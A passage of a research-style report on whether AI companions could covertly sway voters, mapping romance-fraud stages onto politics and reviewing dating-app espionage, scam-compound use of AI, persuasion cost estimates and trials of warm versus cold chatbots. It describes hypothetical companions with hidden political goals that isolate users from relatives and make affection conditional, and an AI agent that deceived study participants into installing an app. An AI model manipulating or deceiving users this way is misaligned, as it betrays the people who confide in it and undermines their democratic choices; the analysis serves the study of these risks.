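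Meta removed the accounts but described them quite differently, as low-quality fakes. It said that none had posted about the election and most had no followers. Doublethink Lab later reported on suspected China-linked Threads accounts that were mostly critical of the DPP, and counted more than 25 million views for posts from 100 of them, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). Meta and Doublethink Lab may have been looking at different accounts. View counts also don't show how anyone voted, and these were public posts, which don't require anyone to form a bond.

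### Recruitment, intelligence and a smear in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced much better evidence that dating apps can lead people to act, but the actions are sabotage and espionage. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, lists several arrests. In July 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine arrested a woman, aged 49, whom a recruiter had found on a dating site and told to bomb a hotel. In November, an unemployed man in Nikopol was arrested after collecting information on Ukrainian defensive positions to guide Russian artillery. In January 2026, a 22-year-old man tried to burn down a post office, and his handler made him livestream it.

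These recruits may not have acted out of love or changed their views. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU warns of escalating ‘false flag’ recruitment attempts targeting Ukrainians* describes a typical sequence. Someone posing as a woman chats with a man and collects his personal details. Then a Russian handler contacts him, poses as a Ukrainian security officer, and accuses him of having cooperated with Russia by talking to her. To avoid prosecution, the man must carry out tasks, which can start with delivering a package and end with arson. The relationship gives the handler something to threaten him with, and he obeys because of the threat. In this report's terms, that is compliance without persuasion, and it may even work on a man who believes he is serving Ukraine.

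The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU warns* reports more than 50 attempts in 2026 to lure Ukrainian soldiers to their deaths through online dating. The service says it prevented all of them from succeeding. In one attack in Zaporizhzhia, a soldier arrived for a date and a man in a balaclava stabbed him six times.

Ukrainians have used the same weakness against Russian soldiers. According to EUvsDisinfo, one woman used Tinder profiles to estimate the positions of Russian forces and reported more than 70 of them. A team of cybersecurity professionals posed as women and persuaded soldiers to send photographs, which helped identify a base near Mariupol that Ukrainian forces later destroyed. In August 2024, during Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region, Russia's Interior Ministry urged people in border areas to stop using dating apps, bne IntelliNews reported. Soldiers have strong reasons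 to keep their location secret, yet some revealed it to a stranger they found attractive, which suggests that a romantic conversation can greatly lower people's guard. But a soldier can reveal his location in one careless message, without changing any of his beliefs.

Tinder has also been used in a political smear. In November 2018 a Ukrainian student's Facebook account accused a senior police official of sexual harassment and showed screenshots of a Tinder conversation in which he seemed to threaten her. Just Security's *Next Step in Disinformation* explains that the account and the conversation were fake. The student later said someone had offered her about $50 for access to her Facebook account and then forced her to file a formal complaint. Prosecutors identified 11 people involved in this and other information attacks, and said the perpetrators had received $10,000. There was no clear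 evidence that Russia was behind it.

The smear shaped opinion, at least for a few days. Thousands of people commented on or shared the post, and many directed their anger at the police and the government as a whole. But the operation involved no courtship and used Tinder only as a believable setting for a scandal, so it resembles document forgery more than romance fraud.

### Warnings in Poland

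Polish warnings go further than the published cases. In a June 2026 interview in Rzeczpospolita, *Uważaj, z kim randkujesz w sieci* ("Watch who you date online"), Łukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, put the likelihood that foreign services use dating apps this way in Poland at 100%. He reasoned that, statistically, it must have happened, but named no Polish case. In a loosely similar German case, the country's military counterintelligence service confirmed in 2023 that Russian agents were using Tinder to find sources in the armed forces.

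Poland has a wider problem with espionage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the country's Internal Security Agency had opened as many espionage investigations in two years as in the previous three decades, with 62 arrests. Across Europe, many people involved in sabotage were "disposable agents" recruited online, and some did not know they were working for Moscow. But online recruitment can happen in a Telegram group or through a job advert, so these figures don't show how often romance played a part. Olejnik's estimate is a reasonable guess about recruitment, but it isn't evidence about how people vote.

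### No known operation has used an AI companion

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented operation has used an AI companion to change votes. The Tinder bots followed a script, and the Taiwanese accounts posted in public. In the best-known case linking a companion to political violence, a man went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow after confiding in a chatbot, but no operator had given the chatbot a political goal.

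The absence of known cases is only some reassurance. NewsGuard could spot the Taiwanese network because its posts were public and anyone could compare the account names and working hours. A companion with a hidden goal would leave its traces in conversations that only the user and the company can read. A less worrying explanation is that operators may see no need to build a product that people confide in if cheap public posts get 25 million views.

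### The stages, one by one

The table gives a political counterpart for each of the seven stages of Whitty's model. "Documented" means someone has done it for a political purpose, whether or not it worked. "Plausible" means no case is known, but the mechanism could carry over from fraud. "Doubtful" means there is a specific reason to expect it to fail.

| Stage in romance fraud | Political counterpart | Status |
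|---|---|---|
| 1. Victim hopes for an ideal partner | A voter who wants company and whose vote matters to the operator | Documented for choice by age, sex or place; plausible for choice by loneliness |
| 2. Ideal profile | An attractive match, or a persona that suits the user | Documented for dating profiles; plausible for companions |
| 3. Grooming | A period of friendly, apolitical contact | Documented for public accounts, though Meta disputes the largest case; plausible for private chats |
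| Late in 3: a small gift | Sharing a post or signing a petition | Plausible |
| 4. Sting | A request to vote, switch sides or stay at home | Documented as an attempt, with no measured effect |
| 4. Sting, without a request | A gradual change of opinion | Plausible |
| 5. Continuation | Keeping the opinion in place until polling day | Plausible |
| 6. Sexual abuse | Threats of exposure unless the person acts | Documented for sabotage, with other kinds of threat; doubtful for votes |
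| 7. Re-victimisation | A new approach after the person finds out | Doubtful |

The early stages carry over well, and a companion would make some of them unnecessary. A scammer has to find lonely people and earn their trust, but companion users come on their own, and many already confide in the companion. The Tinder bots also had to ask people how they planned to vote, whereas a companion with memory might already have this information from months of conversation.

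Carter's "set-up" would be easy to adapt. A companion could remark in the spring that it can't stand people who break their promises, and repeat this in the autumn when a candidate changes position on taxes. The user would probably see a consistent character with values, just as James's preference for email seemed like normal caution. Nobody has documented this in a companion, and it would be hard to identify because sincere friends also have values and apply them to politicians.

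Isolation is also plausible but would have to work differently. A scammer needs the victim to keep quiet about money because a relative might recognise the fraud. A relative who hears that someone has turned against the mayor will probably just argue about it. An AI companion would gain more by presenting relatives as people who don't really understand the user, so that the user takes their arguments less seriously.

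At the sting, a scammer has to invent an emergency, such as an arrest or an operation, and the victim can ask for proof. A political operator can use an election's real deadline, so "vote tomorrow" is urgent without any lie. But an operator who wants to change an opinion may do better to avoid a sting altogether. A direct request can make the user wonder why a companion cares who wins, while a doubt about a candidate's competence, as in Burtell and Woodside's example of the televised debate, can pass as ordinary conversation. A stage model centered on the request would miss this kind of influence.

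The pressure to continue is weaker in politics. Romance scam victims kept paying partly because the promised meeting always seemed close, and partly because they had already spent so much. A voter has no similar reward to wait for and hasn't lost anything yet. Cognitive dissonance might still help the operator, since someone who has argued for a candidate in front of friends may explain away later bad news about that candidate. This depends on the user having taken a public position, which could be one reason for the operator to ask the user to share a post first.

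Threats would work poorly on votes because nobody can watch a voter in the booth. The Russian handlers, by contrast, can see whether a post office is burning, and one of them demanded a livestream. A blackmailer could still demand visible acts, such as a donation or a public endorsement. Re-victimisation is the least likely tactic to carry over, because it depends on the victim knowing about the fraud and wanting the money back. A voter who discovered the influence could change their mind again, without needing the help that a fake police officer offers fraud victims.

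### When does persuasion by a friend become manipulation?

A friend who argues for a candidate over dinner does nothing wrong, even if we listen only because of the friendship. But the friend would be manipulating us, and we would have good reason to object, if they hid the purpose of the argument, lied about who they are, or exploited our dependence on them.

We weigh advice partly by what the adviser stands to gain, so a hidden motive matters if knowing about it would change how much we trusted the advice. Payment and instructions from someone else are motives of this kind. A friend's wish to change our mind about taxes is not, and nobody expects her to announce it. If a companion praises a candidate because its operator told it to, the operator's instructions matter in this way, even if every fact the companion gives is true and the user knows that it is software.

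The dispute over the 2017 Tinder bot was mostly about false identity. The opening question made the bot's political purpose fairly obvious, but matches thought they were talking to the person in the photograph and that this person lived nearby. Often neither was true. In *Tinder nightmares*, which introduces an article written with Doug Guilbeault, Robert Gorwa (2017) called this deception "fundamentally anti-democratic", whichever side used it. The founders had already written that Tinder was "too casual a platform for users to feel hoodwinked". They may be right that few people minded, but matches who never realised that a program had written the messages could not have complained about it. The casual setting also doesn't explain why the bot needed to use someone else's photograph.

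By contrast, a human campaign on the same apps was at most a very mild case of manipulation. Huck's *How Tinder became a weapon in the Russia-Ukraine war* reports that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some volunteers, including a woman who worked in finance in Vilnius, set their dating apps to Russia and told their matches about the war. They also gave a false location, and their matches had presumably hoped for a date. Still, the Russians were talking to the real person in the profile, and she told them what she wanted them to know.

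Exploited dependence is the hardest of the three to define, because wanting to keep a friend's good opinion is part of any friendship. A reasonable test is whether the partner makes affection conditional on the user's political opinion. Dan did much the same to Peggy when she refused him money. When human friends fall out over politics, each loses a friend. An AI companion can threaten to withdraw its affection without its operator losing anything comparable, while the user may lose the conversation they rely on every evening. Telling users about the tactic would not fully solve this, because people can recognise emotional blackmail and still give in to it.

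Some people would reject most of this concern. They would argue that adults may take their politics from whomever they like, including a husband, a priest, a pop star or a radio host who flatters them, and that nobody checks whether these influences are rational. On this view, people who find a chatbot wiser than their relatives are free to listen to it, and a government that decides which relationships may influence a vote is more dangerous than any chatbot. *The Ethics of Political Bots* (Haeg, 2017) offers a limited argument for letting private individuals use bots that pose as people to influence political opinions. Such tools can also open politics to more people. The founders of the 2017 bot told i-D that a disability activist had found canvassing more accessible this way because she could do it in her own time and on her own terms.

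This argument is strong when people really choose who persuades them. A user who signs up for a companion that openly campaigns for the Greens has no more reason to complain than someone who marries a party activist. But when the persuader is hidden, respect for the adult's choice is a reason to object. The user of a companion with a hidden goal chose a friend without knowing that the operator would be trying to influence them, and the Taiwanese man who answers a dating profile did not choose to hear from an office in China.

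Dependence is a closer call, since adults are free to form attachments that later give someone power over them, and often do. The argument seems to me to hold completely, or nearly so, in ordinary cases of unintended reinforcement. A person who complains about landlords to an agreeable AI companion has chosen to talk to it, nobody is hiding a political aim, and plenty of human friends would have agreed too.

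## Which stages does automation make cheaper?

Scam compounds, the guarded sites that run much of the world's romance-baiting, give some idea of what it would cost a political operator to befriend voters in order to win their votes. The compounds produce relationships in bulk and have a strong commercial reason to automate anything software can do more cheaply than a person.

### Most of the work is conversation

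Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scam workers, largely survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them between 2022 and 2025 through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and spoke only to people who were physically safe. They made no recordings, so the findings are based on written notes.

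The researchers worked out staff roles in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar from floor plans drawn by trafficking survivors, and the compound's HR staff confirmed the numbers. The division assigned 87% of its staff to first contact and trust-building. The remaining 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and the technical systems. Once a target trusted a scam worker, the worker had to pass the conversation to a senior colleague, and 127 of the 145 insiders described such a hand-over. One worker kept targets interested until the relationship seemed stable, then transferred the account and never learned how the other team took the money.

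The 87% is a share of the workforce in a single division. Conversation probably takes up a smaller share of that division's spending, because senior staff presumably cost more than captives. But some other things a scam needs are very cheap. One worker had heard that a copy of a fake trading platform cost just over $200.

Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all 34 used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate, to make rough drafts sound like a particular kind of person, and to draft replies from a pasted chat history. One worker spoke no English and relied on ChatGPT for all of it. Managers, fearing government surveillance, told workers to avoid Chinese models. More ambitious uses, such as generating opening messages or letting one worker run several AI-drafted chats at once, were much less common. Nobody described a compound where AI handled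 the whole trust-building phase.

### Coerced labour is still cheap

The insiders said this is because trafficked workers cost less than API access, which means paying an AI company for each message a program sends to its model. Compounds also make money from their captives by charging them inflated prices for basic amenities, and one family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar.

A rough calculation suggests that people could be cheaper than software. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, paid about five cents in AI costs for a short political chat. At that rate, ten chats a day with one person would cost about $15 a month. As a hypothetical comparison, if a compound spent $600 a month feeding, housing and guarding a worker who kept 100 conversations going, each conversation would cost $6 a month. AI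 prices would have to fall by 60% to match that. Good AI translation and drafting tools also reduce the cost of using human workers, because each worker can handle more conversations.

Gressel and colleagues expected falling API prices to lead to full automation eventually. They thought police raids would also encourage automation, since software doesn't need housing as workers do. Reports from 2026 describe a lot of AI use in the compounds, but people still work there.

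AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) profiles Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built on American AI models. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month, from at least 17 countries. That is more than 1,600 people a day, so most can't have received much more than an opening message.

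AP found that such software can also generate replies automatically, help create believable characters and track employees' performance. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by the Washington security nonprofit C4ADS, found that developers had built models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into the same tools. Automatic replies are a step towards conversations that don't need a scam worker. But Koorimannil's supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons, and satellite images show at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025. Criminals would have less reason to build compounds for workers if they expected software to replace those workers soon.

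Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, has also seen more and more generative AI in romance scams since 2025, when it noticed little. Its *Fauxmantic Overtures* describes a network that used AI-generated pictures and short videos of attractive older women and wealthy men to lead people to 26 supposed dating sites, but it describes no relationships run by AI.

None of these reports compares the current price of AI with the cost of a captive worker, so it is unclear whether software has become cheaper. Coerced labour may have slowed automation in fraud, but a political operator who pays ordinary wages already has good reason to automate. An office that paid an employee $3,000 a month to keep up 30 conversations would spend $100 on each, compared with $15 for AI in the calculation above.

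### A week of texting with a human and an AI

Automated attention is useful only if people respond to it. To test this, Gressel and colleagues had volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed that the study was about how people form relationships online and that both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced.

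Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. The AI began with small talk and moved on to hobbies and childhood memories. On day four it claimed to have a fever, which invited sympathy. On day five it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on day seven it asked the volunteer to install the app. This is a small version of what Carter calls a set-up, because the AI had worked the app into its story before it made the request. The AI also took minutes to reply and made typing errors, so slow replies and typos are not good evidence that a partner is human.

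Twenty-two people finished the week. They gave the AI a higher overall trust score than the human (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap this large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. The AI also scored higher for reliability, such as keeping promises, but chance could more easily explain that gap. When the partners made their requests, 46% of the participants installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's.

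In a group of 22, those percentages are about ten people and four people. Each participant received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many installed both apps. Gressel and colleagues do not report that number. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard test for paired answers gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18, which is weak evidence. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so some people may have found the productivity app more appealing regardless of who recommended it.

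The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training. Real scam workers, who may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota, might well have done better. The human partners chatted as part of their regular work duties, so other work should not have kept them from replying. Even so, participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, and one described its company as almost addictive. They may have trusted it more because it gave them more attention rather than because it was better at conversation. This distinction matters little for cost, because software can supply attention cheaply.

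The design of the trial made it easier for both partners to build trust. Participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while most people who receive a scammer's first message presumably ignore it or soon lose interest. The results exclude ten of the 32 people who started the main study, who dropped out because, according to the researchers, they lacked time or interest. The partners also introduced themselves as members of the study team. An app recommended by someone from a university study must have seemed fairly safe, and installing it cost nothing.

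The trial doesn't show whether people complied because of trust. The researchers measured trust at the end of the week but don't report whether the people who trusted a partner most were the ones who installed the app. They also didn't try to change anyone's opinion. Still, the trial is good evidence that an AI from early 2025 could keep people interested for a week, and make them feel heard, at least as well as humans with a little training.

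### Which tasks automation saves most on

No study has measured the savings for each task, so the ranking in this table is a judgement based on how much labour each task takes in fraud and how much of that labour AI already does or could do.

| Rank | Task | How scam compounds do it | What automation saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daily attention | Many workers message targets for weeks or months | The most labour, because this phase is long and AI can keep many chats going |
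| 2 | Translation | Workers routinely use ChatGPT | Nearly all the cost of staff who speak the target's language |
| 3 | Memory of personal details | Workers ask for key facts early and paste in old chats | Time spent rereading, and mix-ups between targets |
| 4 | First contact | Workers send scripted messages in bulk | A little, because scripts and bulk messages are already cheap |
| 5 | Finding targets | Compounds buy contact data and create fake profiles | Some work on pictures and screening, but not the cost of reaching people |
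| 6 | The request | Senior staff take over | Very little, because this phase is short and errors are expensive |

Daily attention comes first partly because its cost determines whom scammers pursue. Scam workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or remain doubtful, because weeks of attention would cost too much. Once software makes attention almost free, scammers can be less selective and court people who would never have been worth a worker's time. In politics, nearly everyone would fail to justify a worker's time, since each person has only one vote.

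Translation would help foreign operators most, because it lets them approach voters in a country whose language none of their staff can write. Koorimannil's targets in 17 countries show that translation can do this for fraud. Memory matters too, but it needn't be perfect. The AI in the seven-day trial once forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself again, but recovered easily by apologising for being forgetful. An AI companion may already have such details in its saved notes.

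The scam workers' bosses refuse to delegate the request for money. Insiders explained that a mistake at this stage could waste weeks of grooming, and that senior staff also have to read the target's emotions, answer objections and manage the fake platform. The researchers think extraction will probably remain a human job even if AI takes over the earlier phases. A political request is much simpler. It involves no money laundering, and a failed attempt loses the operator one vote, so paying a skilled person to make it would rarely be worthwhile. The bigger risk is that a user sends a screenshot of a clumsy attempt to a journalist and exposes the whole operation.

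### What it costs to change one mind

Automation saves much less on finding people who will talk, and in politics this can be the largest expense. A simple formula shows why:

cost per persuaded person = cost per person contacted ÷ (share who engage × share who change their view)

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator pays five cents per person to show 1,000 people an advert inviting them to chat with an AI about a policy. If 2% of them (20 people) start a conversation and 5% of those (one person) change their view, the operator has spent $50 to change one person's view. The 5% should include only people who would not have changed their view anyway.

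Doubling either share would halve the cost, but engagement matters more in practice because it can rise much further. Perhaps 2% of strangers respond to the advert, while half of an AI companion's users might go along with a conversation that it starts. This 25-fold increase would reduce the cost from $50 to $2. Better arguments could not achieve the same reduction, because the chatbot would have to change the views of 125% of the people it talked to.

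The formula leaves out the cost of the conversation itself. Including it means adding the cost of one conversation divided by the share of people who change their view. The table shows this calculation for five invented cases. The second assumes a person paid $18 an hour types for ten minutes, and the fourth uses the earlier figure of $15 for a month of daily AI chats.

| Illustrative case | Cost per contact | Share who engage | Cost per conversation | Share who change their view | Cost per persuaded person |
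|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert leads strangers to a short AI chat | $0.05 | 2% | $0.05 | 5% | $51 |
| Same advert, but a paid person types | $0.05 | 2% | $3 | 5% | $110 |
| Same advert, with an AI twice as persuasive | $0.05 | 2% | $0.05 | 10% | $25.50 |
| Disguised chatbot courts strangers for a month | $0.05 | 2% | $15 | 5% | $350 |
| AI companion raises the policy with existing users | $0.05 | 50% | $0.05 | 5% | $3 |

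Replacing the paid person with AI saves $59 per persuaded person. Making the AI free would save only one more dollar, because nearly all the remaining cost comes from the adverts. Falling API prices therefore make little difference to the cost of short political chats.

They do matter for a month of courtship, which is by far the most expensive case in the table. A scammer can afford it because one victim may pay tens of thousands of dollars. A political operator would have to change the views of about a third of the people it courted to match the short chat's cost per person persuaded. Unless a bond makes people much easier to persuade, befriending strangers for their votes looks like a waste of money, even with AI.

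An existing AI companion avoids this problem because its users, or the company behind it, already pay for the daily conversations. An operator who controls it gets the relationship at no extra cost. The companion with a hidden goal therefore makes more economic sense than the disguised chatbot, even though the chatbot most closely resembles romance fraud. The $3 figure leaves out the cost of building an app that people want to confide in, or of gaining influence over a company that has one. It also holds only if users stay when their companion starts talking about policy.

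### The published estimate

Chen and colleagues did this kind of calculation with real prices. They first measured how persuasive a chatbot is once someone talks to it, using two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. The first experiment tested support for letting immigrants in the country illegally pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy, and a comparison group watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which roughly 5 remained five weeks later. The second experiment replaced the teacher video with 30–60 second campaign adverts, and the chatbot again did no better than the adverts.

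Then they tried to get people to talk to the chatbot outside a survey. About $200 of adverts on Meta's platforms led to 55 conversations, which cost $3.68 each including the AI. Assuming the 5-point effect would hold, they divided this cost by 5% and got $74 per persuaded voter. The AI accounted for just over 1% of this. Offering people a dollar to chat reduced the figure to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, reduced it to $48.

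Chen and colleagues based their estimate for traditional campaigning on YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip, at five cents per view. People who watch an advert at home pay less attention than survey participants, so they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain outside the survey. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used 1%, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05 and gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter. According to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), the final version of their paper in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has almost the same figures, $48–75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods.

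The estimate that chatbots are cheaper depends on assuming that the adverts keep only 1% of the effect measured in the survey, while the chatbot keeps all of it. If the adverts kept 14%, the median expert's figure, they would cost about $7 per voter, far less than any version of the chatbot. They would match the cheapest version if they kept just over 2%.

Chen and colleagues chose such a low figure because field experiments often find that campaigns barely change anyone's mind, and because experts tend to be overconfident when they estimate persuasion. But the same caution should apply to chatbots. The researchers noticed that people who came through Meta seemed less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than those from Prolific. They also measured support for policies, so treating each change as a vote is a further assumption. Their numbers therefore don't establish that chatbots are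 cheaper than adverts.

Their finding that traditional methods are easier to scale is more convincing. YouTube estimated that a month of adverts could reach 42 million people, none of whom would have to agree to a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering a dollar, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a campaign that talked to all of them would gain only an estimated 5,500 votes.

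By the same method, showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes. The YouTube adverts would produce about as many votes per person reached if they kept 1% of their effect, and roughly 16 times as many if they kept 14%.

Chatbots have also become more persuasive since these experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found that they outperformed standard campaign adverts. The assumption of equal persuasiveness is therefore out of date, and the chatbot's cost per voter should be lower. Greater persuasiveness doesn't help with the 99% of people who ignore an invitation to chat about politics.

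The makers of popular chatbots don't have to overcome that reluctance, because millions of people already open their apps every day. Chen and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them, but warned that long-term use would be expensive. A company that already runs a popular chatbot covers most of that expense in its normal business. So the cheapest way to use friendship for political persuasion is directly open to only a small number of companies. An outside group would have to create a companion people liked, or pay for influence over a company that had one, or pressure, infiltrate or hack it.

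## How attached do people become to a chatbot that seeks a relationship?

A political operator would gain little from controlling a popular companion chatbot if users didn't form a real bond with it. To measure how strong that bond is, researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a warm or a cold chatbot and track their attachment as it forms. These experiments are a better guide than romance fraud, because fraud victims believed that a human loved them and describe their attachment after losing money.

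In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour in a study of more than 3,500 British adults. Such behaviour invites a bond, for example through simulated emotion, self-disclosure and claims of shared experience.

### Turning warmth up and down inside a model

The simplest way to make a chatbot warm is to instruct it to be warm, but users can undo this by asking it to act more like a tool. In simulated tests on models given written instructions, such requests changed relationship-seeking by about four points on a ten-point scale. Kirk and colleagues wanted a setting that participants could not change, so they used a steering vector.

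Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If h is the activations, v the steering vector and λ the steering strength, the layer passes on h + λv instead of h.

To find the vector, the researchers generated about 16,000 training examples, each with a warm reply and a cold reply to the same message. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold one more likely. The trial applied the vector to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, at five strengths from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model's behavior unchanged. If a user mentioned a bad day at work, the coldest version might list ways to reduce stress, while the warmest might claim to know the feeling.

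In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed warmer as the vector's strength increased, and its replies remained coherent. But the vector also increased sycophancy, raising the score on a standard test from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but its warm versions probably still agreed with people more than the cold ones did. Real companion chatbots also tend to combine affection with agreement, so the trial is fairly realistic, but we can't tell from it which of the two creates the bond.

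### Four weeks of weekday conversations

The main trial recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race. Each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose the warmth of the chatbot, whether it had a memory of earlier chats, and whether the participant discussed personal wellbeing or debated UK policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each.

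Every Friday, participants in the main trial rated their attachment on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

| Outcome | What participants rated | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
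| Reliance | Wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions; using its information or advice | +2.7 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts with it | +2.5 |

All four differences are statistically significant, although the last two only narrowly. The comparison was with a deliberately cold chatbot, so the gap between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one is probably smaller. But the participants spent no more than about three and a half hours with the AI, and two-thirds of them had not used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. People who choose a companion and talk to it every night may become much more attached.

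A warmer chatbot may have done little to increase self-disclosure because people were already willing to confide. Across all versions of the chatbot, comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100, while the other three measures averaged between 42 and 50. An operator who wants to learn what worries a user may therefore not need an especially affectionate chatbot.

The topic of conversation affected reliance and self-disclosure more than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance and 6.7 points higher on self-disclosure than those who debated policy. The gap in self-disclosure more than doubled over the month, from 4.2 to 9.3 points. Some of the difference in reliance may come from the question used to measure it, because it is easier to act on advice about a quarrel with a sister than on an argument about railway ownership.

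Attachment peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to +0.5 and was lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that shows too much emotion, or claims experiences it can't have had, may similarly put people off.

The researchers also scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model matched a strength of about +0.3, fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

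### Liking faded while wanting grew

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it. A smoker can crave cigarettes while enjoying them less and less. In the first session of the trial, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones.

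Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of about 1.9 points per week, and slightly faster with the warm versions. In human relationships, excitement normally fades and usually gives way to a deeper understanding, but here the sense of being understood also fell over the same period.

However, most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. They may have noticed their attachment only then, or people may feel a little sad at the end of most things they have done every day for a month.

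To test behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either leave at once or say goodbye to the AI first. 44% chose to say goodbye, even though it took extra time and their pay was fixed. Participants' odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had used the AI only once. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average, so some of the goodbyes were probably just good manners.

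Participants who had talked to a warm version were also 5.8 points more likely to want AI companionship in the future. A single session had no such effect a month later, so this interest seems to depend on repeated contact.

Averages can hide a smaller group that reacts strongly, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency.

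For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person showed this dependency pattern. The figure was one in 11 for emotional conversations with a warm version compared with political conversations with a cold one. Combined with the published odds ratios, these figures imply that about 25% of people who used a warm version showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those who used a cold one. In the second comparison, the shares were about 27% and 18%. So roughly a fifth of the people who used a cold version also showed this supposed sign of dependency.

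That makes "dependency" too strong a word for what the trial measured. Participants were sorted by the direction of each change, so someone who became slightly sadder on Fridays and slightly more bored during the week would count. The one-in-23 result is also fairly weak statistically (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test for an increase). The one-in-11 result is more convincing (p = 0.002) and closer to how people use companions.

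### Memory matters less than repeated contact

In the trial, giving the chatbot a memory had almost no effect on how appealing people found it or how attached they became. Half the participants had a chatbot with access to summaries of their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed, rating its apparent memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other half. Memory made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, by 3 points, while warmth did so by 14.

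Among versions without memory, the warm ones also seemed more personalised than the cold ones, by 13 points. Friendliness alone can apparently make people feel that a chatbot knows them.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a later trial by Google DeepMind, had similar results. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of earlier sessions, and a third's had a profile based on a long survey about their lives. Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day, at about the same rate. Personalisation also made no difference to how many of the AI's impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of over-reliance.

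Memory did have some small effects. Participants whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions made an average of 3.3 personal disclosures, compared with 3.0 in the group without personalisation. Chance could explain that gap, but their disclosures increased faster over the five days. They also accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions. Akbulut and colleagues treated these results as exploratory and analysed only people who completed all five days, which excludes anyone who tired of the chatbot and quit.

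The two trials suggest that memory does not create the bond people form in the first few weeks, and that switching it off would not prevent one. This may be because users already know that an AI companion talks to other people, whereas a romance scammer who forgets a target's divorce risks revealing that he is writing to dozens of others. Memory may matter more over a longer period. A user would probably be more hurt if a companion forgot their mother's death after a year of conversations than if it forgot a hobby after a week.

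An operator could also use memory to choose which political arguments to try on a user, rather than to build closeness. Saved notes might reveal that the user is angry about rent or worried about a hospital closing. We can't tell from the null results for attachment whether this would work.

### Companions that discourage users from leaving

In these trials, the researchers decided when a conversation ended. Commercial apps often earn more when users stay longer, and some make it harder to leave.

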